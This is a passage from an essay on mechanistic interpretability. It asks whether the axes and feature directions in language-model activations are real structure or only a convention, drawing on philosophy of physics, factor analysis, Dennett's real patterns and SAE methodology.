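In the four language models tested, the best coordinate for a concept scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on average, well above the 0.63 to 0.65 for random sets of tokens. But these scores don't make single coordinates good detectors. A score of 0.87 could mean that a coordinate is positive for 87 percent of the examples and 13 percent of everything else. In a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, that coordinate would flag about 20,000 unrelated tokens along with 43 or 44 of the 50 examples.

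Near-perfect detection required a vote among many coordinates, with a median of 41 per concept in one comparison on Gemma 3-4B. Such a vote adds up signs with weights of +1 or −1, so it amounts to reading the sign pattern along a direction that involves dozens of axes. The method does not have to learn these weights by training. Flipping a concept's signs while the model ran made related tokens less likely, but again only with many coordinates, at least 200 to 500.

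The paper reports no test on rotated axes. Its controls use random sets of tokens, untrained models, shuffled signs and random flips. The random sets show that the concepts are present in the activations, and the untrained models show that training put most of them there. But a concept can be present without aligning better with the native axes than with rotated ones. After a rotation, the analyst would still have thousands of coordinates from which to pick the best.

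We can predict how some of the results would fare in rotated axes. For example, Nalagatla and colleagues replaced every coordinate of the final vector with +1 or −1 according to its sign, and the original top prediction still ranked among the output matrix's top five 56 to 94 percent of the time. If a vector's coordinates look like Gaussian draws, the vector of their signs has a cosine of about 0.8 with the original, so it points in roughly the same direction whichever axes we use. Rotated axes might even work better, since outliers make the coordinates less Gaussian in the native axes.

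The comparison with a small nonlinear network has the same weakness. Nalagatla and colleagues found that the network detected concepts no better than logistic regression, which suggests that the concepts are linearly readable. They took this as evidence that reading each coordinate separately is enough, but logistic regression uses a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so it can read along any direction. The result therefore doesn't show which axes are best.

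The score does depend on the axes, but it is harder to interpret because a high score partly reflects where zero falls among a coordinate's values. If a coordinate is positive for half the vocabulary, its score can't exceed 0.75, even if every example has the same sign. To score 0.87, a coordinate needs to have the same sign for at least 74 percent of the vocabulary. Rotating the axes would change where zero falls too, so a good control would also repeat the analysis after subtracting each coordinate's average.

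The native axes may well have some advantage here, since de Varda and colleagues found a small one in other language models. Rotating the stored activations and recomputing the scores would show how large it is.

### Checking what the tool contributed

No single check is enough to rule out analyst-relative privilege, because each has its own blind spot.

| Check | What it can expose | When it can mislead |
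|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on rotated axes | A result that any axes would give | The method ignores rotations |
| Change the dataset | A pattern that depends on one collection of text | Both datasets have the same gaps |
| Change the method, its seed or its settings | Directions that come from the training procedure | Both methods have the same bias |
| Change the activations and watch the output | Directions that don't affect behaviour | The change uses a pathway that is normally inactive |

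The last problem is easiest to see with two coordinates. Suppose the first is 1 for questions and −1 for statements, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output but is 0 for every input. An analyst tests the direction (1, 1) by taking a statement's activations, (−1, 0), and replacing their component along that direction with the component from a question's activations, (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The output changes, as it would if the model used this direction to represent questions, even though the second coordinate normally never distinguishes questions from statements.

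Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that methods that search for such directions can produce this kind of illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the practical examples were artifacts of how they trained and evaluated their methods. Either way, it helps to check that an intervention produces activations the model could plausibly reach on real inputs.

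A neuron viewer has to list directions in some order, and listing them by unit is easy and lets everyone refer to the same ones. An analyst can reasonably start from unit 417 because the viewer has a page for it, but the page is not evidence that the model itself is organised by unit.

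## When is a choice of axes only a convention?

A convention, in this sense, is a choice among descriptions that fit the facts equally well. The prime meridian is a convention, but the equator is not. The Earth's rotation determines where the poles are, and the equator is the circle halfway between them. Nothing comparable determines where longitude is zero. An international conference chose Greenwich in 1884, and maps measured from Paris or Beijing would have been just as accurate.

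### Reichenbach's measuring rods

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a classic account of such choices in *The Philosophy of Space and Time* (1928). Before we can measure a length in metres, we have to tie the word "metre" to a physical object, at that time a metal bar kept near Paris. Reichenbach called this a *coordinative definition*. It can't be true or false, because "metre" has no earlier meaning to check it against.

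Comparing lengths in different places requires another such definition. If we carry a rod from Paris to Rome, we can't use a second rod to check whether it kept its length, since both might have stretched by the same proportion. Reichenbach imagined *universal forces*, which stretch all materials alike and can't be blocked by any shield. Suppose rods laid out on a surface give the measurements we would expect on a dome. We can conclude that the surface is curved, or that it is flat and a universal force distorts the rods. Both descriptions predict the same measurements. Reichenbach proposed setting universal forces to zero by definition, which makes the shape of the surface a matter of fact.

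A convention can be one small part of an otherwise factual description. The choice of axes for a layer's activations may be a convention, but once we have chosen them, it is a fact that the kurtosis along one of them is 40.

The definition also leaves open *which* facts the descriptions have to fit. Ismael and van Fraassen (2003), in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, make a similar point about sewing machines. A part that contributes nothing to sewing is superfluous to someone who wants to sew, but it may matter a lot to an antique collector. The axes of a residual stream can be a convention if the descriptions only have to fit the function the model computes, but not if they also have to fit how well the model works after rounding.

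### Two things that are not conventions

A description can depend on a point of view without being a convention. Ismael and van Fraassen mention a navigator who reports an iceberg ten miles to the north-east. The report is relational because it means north-east of that ship, and a navigator on a second ship would report another direction. But neither navigator is free to choose the direction. The principal axes of a layer's activations are also relational, since they depend on the dataset, but for a given dataset and inner product the analyst usually cannot choose them.

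Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, gives acceleration as an example of something real that looks different from different perspectives. In Newtonian physics, two coordinate systems that accelerate relative to each other assign different accelerations to the same object, but there are good reasons to think that acceleration is real. By contrast, "twice as hot" on an everyday temperature scale is only an artefact of the scale. 100°C is twice 50°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 212 and 122.

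A choice of axes can also be useful whether or not it is a convention. The prime meridian and the equator are both useful, but only the prime meridian is a convention. A direction in a network is easier to talk about if it has a label that people understand, but that may reflect our vocabulary rather than the network.

### The inference from symmetry

Physicists have a standard way of finding artefacts of description. Newton believed that every object has an absolute velocity, meaning a speed and direction through space itself. Suppose we add 5 mph northwards to the velocity of everything in the universe. The distances between objects stay the same, and if Newton's laws held before the change, they still hold. Many physicists and philosophers conclude from this that absolute velocity does not exist.

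Dasgupta justifies this conclusion by arguing that nobody could detect absolute velocity. The justification can't be that absolute velocity plays no role in the theory, because an object's absolute velocity now helps determine its absolute velocity later. Suppose a device displays "at rest" when we present it with an object at rest. In the universe with 5 mph added, the object is moving, but everything has the same relative position as before, including the parts of the display, so the device still displays "at rest". Since the laws hold in that universe too, this is how such a device would really behave, so it can't distinguish rest from motion.

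The remaining step is a version of Occam's razor, which favours theories without undetectable quantities if they are otherwise about as good as their rivals. Newton knew that absolute velocity was undetectable, but according to Dasgupta he was reasonable to believe in it because the only known alternative couldn't account for rotation.

Ismael and van Fraassen treat the difference a transformation makes as an artefact only if the transformation preserves both the laws and everything we can perceive. Preserving the laws isn't enough. In a theory with exactly three objects, each either a black triangle or an orange square, swapping the two kinds turns every permitted world into another permitted world, but we can see the difference between three black triangles and three orange squares.

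Two systems can look the same even when the difference between them is more than a convention. In a Newtonian world, an empty rotating bucket can look exactly like one at rest, but water added to the rotating bucket would climb its sides. Similarly, two neural networks may give the same outputs on every prompt in a benchmark and different outputs on other prompts, so agreement on the benchmark doesn't make the difference between them a convention.

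### Which transformations count?

The main objection to this inference is that we first have to decide which transformations are symmetries. Belot (2013), in *Symmetry and Equivalence*, shows the problem with defining a symmetry as any transformation that turns solutions of a theory's equations into solutions. Under that definition, swapping any two solutions and leaving the others alone is a symmetry. If symmetries connect only descriptions of the same situation, then any two solutions describe the same situation, and the theory is useless.

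Stricter mathematical definitions have problems too. A weight on a spring can move according to

$$q(t)=A\cos t+B\sin t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on how it started. A standard definition of symmetry for differential equations allows transformations that change $A$ and $B$ to any other values. It therefore treats a motionless weight as equivalent to a bouncing one. Another standard definition, which requires a symmetry to preserve the system's energy function, is too strict in some cases. It excludes the 5 mph change, because that changes the kinetic energy.

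Dasgupta concludes that the definition of a symmetry has to mention observation, so that a symmetry preserves both the laws and how things appear. A list of physical quantities to preserve wouldn't work, because before special relativity everyone would have included spatial distance, which the symmetries of special relativity change. Read and Møller-Nielsen, in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, object that definitions of this kind make symmetry redundant as a guide to what is real. This worry seems fair, because if we already have to know which differences are undetectable, we could apply Occam's razor to them directly.

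Specifying what a transformation has to preserve is easier for a neural network, because we can require the same output for every input. Requiring only the same training loss would repeat the mistake that Belot describes, since any two networks with equal loss would count as equivalent. But Dasgupta's argument doesn't carry over completely, because a network's axes are detectable. Anyone can open the file and see that someone has rotated the weights. So a symmetry of the network's function shows only that the function doesn't depend on the stored axes, not that they are unreal.

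### When laws look simpler in some coordinates

Some coordinates may reveal more about a system than others, even if we can describe it in any coordinates. The philosopher Jill North defends this idea in *Physics, Structure, and Reality* (2021). According to Barrett's review of the book, *Coordinates, Structure, and Classical Mechanics*, North treats laws having a "simple or natural form" in certain coordinates as evidence of underlying structure. Ruetsche, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Author Meets Critics*, identify two principles behind North's approach, inferring the structure that the laws presuppose and positing no more than they require.

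For example, a particle with no forces on it moves in a straight line at constant speed. In Cartesian coordinates, which have straight axes at right angles, this means

$$\ddot x=0,\qquad \ddot y=0,$$

where two dots stand for acceleration. In polar coordinates, which give a distance $r$ from a centre and an angle $\theta$, the same motion obeys

$$\ddot r=r\dot\theta^2,\qquad \ddot\theta=-\frac{2\dot r\dot\theta}{r}.$$

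The extra terms come from the coordinates, not from a force. North infers from the simplicity of the Cartesian version that space has the structure that is the same in all Cartesian systems, such as the distance between two points.

If we turn a Cartesian system by 20 degrees, the laws of physics look just as simple, so the direction of the axes remains a convention. In a neural network, RMSNorm likewise leaves many equally good sets of axes in the residual stream, whereas a ReLU determines the axes.

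Wallace (2016) argues in *Who's afraid of coordinate systems?* that coordinate-based formulations are legitimate for foundational work, where philosophers of physics tend to prefer coordinate-free ones. He also argues that supposedly coordinate-free geometry itself relies on the idea that geometry consists of whatever stays the same under a group of transformations.

North and Wallace agree that coordinates can carry information about structure, but they emphasise different things. For North, a coordinate system is privileged if the laws or the geometry look simple in it. Wallace's framework, as Barrett and Manchak (2024) present it in *What Do Privileged Coordinates Tell Us about Structure?*, starts with a collection of coordinate systems and the transformations between them. A system is privileged if it belongs to the collection.

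Suppose all our coordinate systems for a flat surface have axes at 60 degrees instead of 90. The point $(x,y)$ is then $\sqrt{x^2+xy+y^2}$ from the origin. This formula is clumsier than the Cartesian one, but it is the same in every system in the collection, and the transformations between these systems preserve the same distances as those between Cartesian systems. The collection therefore defines the same geometry as the Cartesian collection. North would have a reason to prefer the Cartesian collection, but on Wallace's approach either would be adequate.

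Neither approach works for every space. Barrett points out that no coordinates on a curved surface give distances the simple Cartesian form. Privileged coordinates in this sense therefore can't distinguish two differently curved surfaces, since neither surface has any. Barrett and Manchak discuss spacetimes so irregular that no two regions are alike. These already have as few privileged coordinates as possible, so adding structure can't reduce the number. However, in *On Privileged Coordinates and Kleinian Methods*, Barrett and Manchak find that privileged coordinates do determine the geometry of several kinds of flat spacetime. This is encouraging for activation spaces, which are also flat.

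Simplicity is a harder problem, because how simple a law looks depends on which terms we allow ourselves to define. North argues that Newton's laws favour Cartesian coordinates, whereas the equations of Lagrangian mechanics, an alternative formulation, have the same form in any coordinates. On this view, the two theories posit different amounts of structure, although most physicists consider them equivalent. Barrett thinks the claim about Newton's laws needs more support. One reason for doubt is that if we define "acceleration" to include the extra terms that appear in polar coordinates, Newton's law has the same form in both coordinate systems.

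### Natural properties

David Lewis addressed this problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Suppose a complicated theory is true. We can invent a predicate $F$ that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true, and to nothing in other worlds. The theory can then be stated as "everything is $F$", which looks extremely simple. To rule this out, Lewis proposed comparing theories only when they are stated in terms of *natural* properties, such as mass and charge. Things that share a natural property resemble each other in a way that things sharing an arbitrary property may not. Naturalness comes in degrees, so a property can be fairly natural without being fundamental.

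For Lewis, two descriptions may fit the observations equally well, but one may still be better because it divides things up along real similarities. Reichenbach would probably have called the choice between them a convention.

Every direction in a layer defines a property of inputs, for example "produces a value above 2 along this direction". Most of these properties are about as arbitrary as $F$. A direction that responds only to French text seems to define a more natural property than one that responds to French text on some topics and computer code on others. But Lewis's proposal doesn't include a way to measure naturalness, and how briefly a property can be described in English is only a rough substitute. A network might also depend on a natural property that people have no word for.

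### Factor analysis: a precedent

Psychologists have argued about rotated axes for about a century. Factor analysis describes people's scores on many tests using a smaller number of underlying factors. Each score is a weighted sum of the factors, plus a part specific to that test. If the factors are uncorrelated and $\Lambda$ is the table of weights, or *loadings*, the model accounts for the correlations between tests through $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$. For any rotation $T$,

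$$(\Lambda T)(\Lambda T)^\top=\Lambda TT^\top\Lambda^\top=\Lambda\Lambda^\top,$$

so rotated factors fit the correlations equally well.

Suppose the correlation is 0.65 between vocabulary and reading scores, 0.65 between maze and jigsaw scores, and 0.33 between all other pairs. The following table gives three sets of loadings that reproduce these correlations.

| Tests | General factor and contrast | Uncorrelated verbal and spatial factors | Verbal and spatial factors with a correlation of 0.51 |
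|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, reading | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.78 and 0.21 | 0.81 and 0 |
| Mazes, jigsaws | 0.70 and −0.40 | 0.21 and 0.78 | 0 and 0.81 |

The first description fits Charles Spearman's view that a general intelligence, $g$, contributes to every test. Louis Thurstone preferred axes with *simple structure*, where each test has loadings close to zero on as many factors as possible. He used this criterion to identify several "primary mental abilities", including verbal and spatial ability. In the table, rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces the general factor with two specialised ones.

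In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that rotation undermines the case for treating $g$ as a thing in the head. If a general factor appears on one set of axes but not on another that fits equally well, the mathematics can't show that the factor is real. Gould applied the same criticism to Thurstone's primary mental abilities.

The psychologist John Carroll replied in a 1995 review that Gould had misunderstood the method, and the statistician David Bartholomew argued in 2004 that Gould's objection to treating factors as things was beside the point. Rotation also doesn't remove the positive correlations that led Spearman to $g$. In the last column of the table, the general factor is gone, but the verbal and spatial factors are now correlated at 0.51. A higher-level general factor, which Thurstone eventually accepted, can explain that correlation.

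Part of this dispute is about fit, and we can settle it with data. A single factor can't produce the correlations above, because it would require the product of the two correlations within pairs (0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42) to equal the product of two correlations across pairs (0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.11). We can also check whether the tests fall into tight groups, as Thurstone's criterion requires. But once we have settled on two factors, we can't determine which pair of axes is right from the correlations alone. We might be able to using other statistics, if the factors aren't Gaussian.

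The rest of the dispute is about causes. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can be positively correlated without any general ability, if each test draws on a large, overlapping sample of many small, independent abilities. So even a single factor that fits perfectly might not correspond to a single cause. But being able to rotate the axes doesn't refute a causal claim. If two ropes pull on a box, we can divide the total force along any pair of axes, but the ropes still pull in two particular directions. Gould was right that the correlations don't determine the axes, but facts about the causes still might.

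### Four tests

These disputes suggest four tests for whether a direction in a network is more than a convention: whether it survives redescription, is independent of the analyst's method, is stable across data, and plays a causal role in the system.

A direction survives redescription if a colleague could find it in the network and its activations after a rotation unknown to them. Every direction still exists after the rotation, so existence alone is not enough. Someone watching the Earth turn could find the equator, but would have to be told that the prime meridian runs through Greenwich. Similarly, the colleague could find the direction with the highest kurtosis, but not the one that used to be column 417, unless something else set it apart.

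A direction can pass this test and still depend on the method. In the example with four tests, an analyst looking for the axis with the most shared variance would find the general factor, and one looking for simple structure would find the verbal and spatial factors. Both results are repeatable, but the axes differ. If methods with different aims lead to the same direction, we have better reason to think it isn't a product of any one method.

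The choice of data can also move an axis. If the battery had three verbal tests for every spatial one, with the same correlations as before, the axis with the most shared variance would turn about 20 degrees towards the verbal tests, while the two groups of tests stayed where they were. In practice, general factors can be much more stable than this. Wendy Johnson and colleagues reported in 2004 that the general factors from three different batteries, taken by the same people, correlated at 0.99 or higher. A direction that changes with the data may still be a relational fact about that data, like the direction of the iceberg, rather than a convention.

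A causal test can distinguish between descriptions that fit all the recorded data equally well. With the box, we could cut one rope and see which part of the pull disappears. With a network, we can change the activations along a direction and see what happens to the output. But an effect alone isn't enough. If a network's output is $3a+4b$, then changing either $a$ or $b$ changes the output, but so does a change along almost any other direction. If the output is instead

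$$3\,\text{ReLU}(a)+4\,\text{ReLU}(b),$$

the two native axes behave differently from rotated ones. The effect of changing $a$ never depends on $b$, or the other way round. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the effect of moving along one of them can depend on where we are along the other.

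## Which kind of privilege would make feature directions more than a convention?

To describe a layer, an analyst chooses axes and parts. The axes let the analyst write each activation vector as a list of numbers, and the parts are the directions into which the analyst then splits the vector. The choice of axes is harmless, but if the choice of parts is just as free, feature directions are a convention.

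### Axes and parts

Suppose a neuron reads the residual stream through a row of weights $w$, and $v$ is a direction that stands for French text. The product $w\cdot v$ measures how strongly French text drives the neuron. If we rotate the whole model by $R$, then

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rv)=w\cdot v.$$

Rotating all parts of the model together may change every coordinate of $v$, but French text still activates the neuron as strongly as before, and the same sentences still produce large values along the direction. This *coordinate freedom* preserves all of a direction's relations to the data and the weights, so it gives us no reason to call the direction a convention. The exception is a model with a part that can't rotate with the rest, such as the frozen output matrix in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026).

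*Decomposition freedom* is more serious. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Imagine a model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes, by adding a colour vector to a shape vector:

$$h=r_{\text{colour}}+s_{\text{shape}}.$$

We can rebuild all nine possible states exactly from six directions, using two at a time, or from nine directions, one for each combination such as "red circle", using one at a time. Both sets of directions rotate along with the model, so we couldn't choose between the sets by fixing the axes.

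Even the six directions aren't fixed. If every input has exactly one colour and one shape, we can add any vector $t$ to all the colour vectors and subtract it from all the shape vectors without changing any sum. So the states determine the difference between the red and blue vectors, but not a direction for red on its own.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, what it represents. Decomposition freedom concerns vehicles. Whether a given direction represents red or warm colours in general is a question about content, and it would remain open even if everyone agreed on the directions.

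### What a crease settles

Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about matching axes relied on the creases in a ReLU network where a neuron's input crosses zero. Suppose neuron $i$ computes $\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$ and the output includes $c_i$ times the result. Crossing the boundary where $w_i\cdot x+b_i=0$ changes the gradient by $c_iw_i$. Rotating or stretching the coordinates changes the boundary's equation but leaves the same inputs on each side, so it can't remove the crease. Whether a neuron is off for one sentence and on for another therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates. GELU has no sharp crease, but it curves most where its input is zero, which gives each neuron a similar boundary.

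The neuron axes are therefore not an artefact of notation. But the creases belong to neurons, and a feature needn't have its own neuron. As de Varda and colleagues note, a privileged axis doesn't have to encode a single interpretable feature.

Knowing the right axes may not even settle what the neurons compute. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Using only the network's own neurons as axes, they searched for circuits, meaning sets of neurons and connections that could compute XOR alone, and for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent labellings each.

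A neuron can have more than one label because its axis doesn't determine which values count as "on". For example, if a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, its value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any value above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5.

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own, but every neuron that reads the stream defines a boundary in it. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 460,000 neurons read a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 112 per dimension. The directions they read are facts about the model, but there are far too many to serve as axes, and they don't determine how to divide up what the stream contains.

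Another network may also compute the same function with different neurons. For example, a network can find the larger of two numbers with one neuron if a direct path carries $a$ past it:

$$\max(a,b)=a+\text{ReLU}(b-a).$$

A network without a direct path could use two more neurons to carry $a$:

$$\max(a,b)=\text{ReLU}(a)-\text{ReLU}(-a)+\text{ReLU}(b-a).$$

The creases of the extra neurons, both at $a=0$, cancel in the output. The function has a crease only where $a=b$, and a third network might carry $b$ instead of $a$. The extra neurons are still a fact about their network rather than a convention, just as a petrol engine has pistons even though an electric motor can turn the same wheel. But the neuron axes describe one network, and not necessarily what any system would have to do to compute the function.

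### Relative to the data, and to a criterion

Directions that activation statistics single out depend on a dataset, but this makes them relational, like the bearing of the iceberg, rather than conventional. The choice of dataset is also not always arbitrary. If we want to explain what a network does with ordinary text, we should use ordinary text. There may also be a reason to favor the training data. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) argues that training is a search for real patterns in the data, and that a model's output for an input depends on which of those patterns the input contains. If this is right, patterns in the training data helped to shape the network, whereas patterns in a dataset that an analyst assembled afterwards did not.

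The choice of criterion is harder to defend. Suppose Smith's model had 100 colours and 100 shapes. An analyst who wants as few active directions as possible will use 10,000 directions, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time. If the analyst wants a short list of directions instead, 200 will do, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. Both lists fit the same activations, so the analyst can't choose between them from the statistics alone.

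Researchers make this kind of choice whenever they train an SAE. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that using an SAE commits the analyst to the theory that features are linear and sparse. The TopK variant adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that when several explanations fit equally well, the choice among them rests on assumptions that researchers rarely validate.

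Checking that each direction is interpretable doesn't solve the problem. In one common test, a judge reads five pieces of text, four of which activate the same component, and tries to pick out the intruder. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses this test with a language model as the judge, but warns that a decomposition can score well even if all its components mean the same thing. In the coloured-shapes model, both "red" and "red circle" would pass easily.

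Sometimes we can do better by comparing the criteria on new data. Suppose an analyst has seen every combination except green squares. The colour and shape vectors predict the missing state:

$$h_{\text{green square}}=h_{\text{green circle}}+h_{\text{red square}}-h_{\text{red circle}}.$$

A list of the eight combinations seen so far, used one at a time, predicts nothing about the ninth. It resembles the memorizing systems in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), whose success depends on the particular sample they encountered. So the parts predict better than the list, whichever dictionary the analyst prefers. But this comparison can't determine the vector $t$, because every choice of $t$ makes the same prediction.

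There is also a criterion with a unique answer. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001) groups together all histories of a process that lead to the same predictions about its future. According to The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, this grouping is provably unique, except in how it treats cases with zero probability. We could similarly group together all of a layer's activation vectors from which the rest of the network produces the same output.

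This would identify the distinctions the network goes on to make, independently of the analyst's choices. However, it yields states rather than parts. For the coloured shapes, we might get nine groups, one for each combination. We couldn't tell from the grouping whether the nine states form a three-by-three grid of colours and shapes or are nine unrelated things, and the choice between six and nine directions depends on that.

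### Getting rich from a pattern

Analyst-relative privilege alone can't make a direction more than a convention, because by definition only the analyst's method sets the direction apart. Pragmatists can object that if describing a network in terms of certain directions helps us predict its behaviour, that is reason enough to take those directions seriously.

In the best-known argument of this kind, Dennett (1991, *Real Patterns*) asks whether beliefs really exist or are just a convenient way to predict what people will do. He starts with a simpler case, six pictures of 900 dots each. A program printed the same five black bars in every picture and then added random noise, from very little in one picture to so much in another that the bars disappeared.

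For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit-by-bit one, whether or not anyone has found it. Sending a picture of bars dot by dot, for example, takes 900 bits. We could instead describe the bars and list the dots that noise has flipped. If noise has flipped a quarter of the dots, an efficient code for the list needs about 730 bits, so this method is still shorter as long as we can describe the bars briefly. If noise has flipped half of them, it saves nothing.

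Dennett's account handles coordinate freedom well. Rewriting the dots in another notation or tilting a symmetrical picture by a few degrees can hide a pattern from us, but the pattern is still there because the shorter description still exists.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong less often. Both make money betting on what comes next. When Brown dismisses the simpler pattern as a mere appearance, Jones replies that he is getting rich by using it. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, where people have made money by selling the patterns but never by betting on them.

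We can apply the same betting test to column 417 of a residual stream. If a label for the column helps us predict its values on new text, the label describes a real pattern. But a label for a random direction may well do the same, so passing the test doesn't make a direction special. To check whether column 417 is special, we can use a rotation control, which compares how well we predict values along the column and along random directions. If we do reliably better on column 417, its privilege is no longer just analyst-relative.

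A stricter test from Millhouse (2021) might help. It judges a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a system as having it, and Millhouse argues that a short program should be enough if the fit is good. Applied carelessly to a network, this test would depend on the storage format. Naming one of 4,096 stored columns takes 12 bits, while specifying an arbitrary direction takes 4,096 numbers. After a rotation, the direction that used to be column 417 needs the long description, and another direction gets the short one. The description "the direction that neuron 3,051 in layer 12 reads" is also short, at about 19 bits for Llama 3.1 8B, and it stays short after a rotation. Short descriptions are evidence about the network only if they refer to its weights or its data, and not to the numbering of its columns.

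Williams and colleagues bring a similar pragmatism to interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues quote this phrase and object to the assumption that a network has only one correct set of joints. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues think we should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different decompositions. A larger SAE splitting one feature into several looks like a failure only if we expected a single correct list of features.

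That is a good answer when the rival descriptions serve different purposes or work at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude such cases. They explained the same behaviour of the same network in terms of the same kind of logic gates, and most of their explanations were still incompatible.

A pragmatist can accept this too. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones both interpret the beliefs of a woman, Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, and neither does better overall, but they disagree in some important cases. Dennett thinks that the patterns they each describe are real, that the observer chooses between them, and that there may be no further fact about what Ella really believes. On this view, a feature direction could describe a real pattern even if choosing it over its rivals were a convention. Dennett declined to say whether his position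 was a kind of realism or instrumentalism (the view that theories are only tools for prediction).

### Would success be a miracle?

Realists such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more than this. They argue that a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned. They call this the *ur-explanation* and hold that it is unique. On their view, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs.

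Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts a famous one for scientific realism. Physics makes very accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. They apply this reasoning twice. First, networks succeed on inputs that weren't in their training data, so their internal representations must correspond at least roughly to things in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what the researcher proposed, then the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should be "realists about features, as variables of computation".

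The argument gives us a good reason to believe that networks have learned *some* structure, but it is less convincing about whether that structure is unique. In the coloured-shapes model, a description with six directions and one with nine predict every activation equally well on the nine combinations, so the success of one would be no more miraculous than the success of the other. Predictions about new combinations might favour the six directions, but they would not determine $t$.

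However, the XOR experiment doesn't refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi. A label like "OR gate" gives only the range a neuron's value falls in, but they require an explanation to match the activations themselves. They also don't claim that researchers can work without assumptions, and they accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and purposes. A realist can hold that there is one ur-explanation and many useful simplifications of it.

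The realist and pragmatist positions may be closer than they seem. A pragmatist who requires a decomposition to succeed on new inputs, at every layer and under intervention is asking for nearly the same evidence as the realist. They would still disagree if several decompositions passed every test, because the realist would suspect that we hadn't yet found the test that separates them, while the pragmatist would think there was nothing left to find.

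In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) hold that conceptual understanding emerges when a model forms features as directions in its activation space. If the choice of directions were entirely free, that claim would have to rest on something else, such as the distinctions the model makes between inputs.

### Singled out and used

A natural compromise is to say that a direction is more than a convention, for a given range of inputs, if the activations on those inputs single it out *and* the network's own later operations use it. The proposal requires both because activation statistics can reflect structure in the text that the network never uses, and almost any direction has some effect on the output if we push hard enough along it.

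*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, draws the distinction behind this proposal. It argues that methods that look at a layer's activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations", which help explain their statistical structure, instead of "features of the model", which the model's computations use. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, are similar. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network mistake an input for one that has the property. But an entire layer can meet these criteria, so they don't pick out directions unless we say more about what "use" means.

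Addition on a clock face is a case where the two conditions agree. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 1 gives 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this as an explanation that might meet their standard. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $\theta a$, where $\theta$ is a whole-number multiple of $2\pi/113$, and represents it as a point on a circle:

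$$h(a)=\cos(\theta a)\,u+\sin(\theta a)\,v.$$

It does this for several values of $\theta$, each with its own plane. Later operations then combine the coordinates by a rule from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta(a+b))=\cos(\theta a)\cos(\theta b)-\sin(\theta a)\sin(\theta b).$$

These planes stand out in the data because the numbers lie on circles in them. The network uses the same planes to do the addition, and Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing individual frequencies.

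However, the two conditions single out a plane here, not a direction. Rotating the circle by $\theta$ moves each number to the position of the next, so the set of points looks the same. The addition rule also works if we measure all the angles from a different starting point and adjust the zero for the answers to match. Unless individual neurons happen to favour particular angles, the choice of $u$ and $v$ as axes is a convention.

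The conditions do not always hold together. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 colours and 100 shapes, only 300 of the 10,000 combinations are common in the data. An SAE with enough entries may well learn one direction for each common combination, including "red circle". These directions would stand out statistically because activity along each would be rare and strong. But if later layers use the state only to name the colour and the shape, with separate weights for each, the network never treats red circles as a unit.

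A simple intervention wouldn't reveal this. Adding the "red circle" direction makes both "red" and "circle" more likely, just as we would expect if the network used it. A better test compares four inputs. If $f$ is any of the network's logits, we calculate

$$f(\text{red circle})-f(\text{red square})-f(\text{blue circle})+f(\text{blue square}).$$

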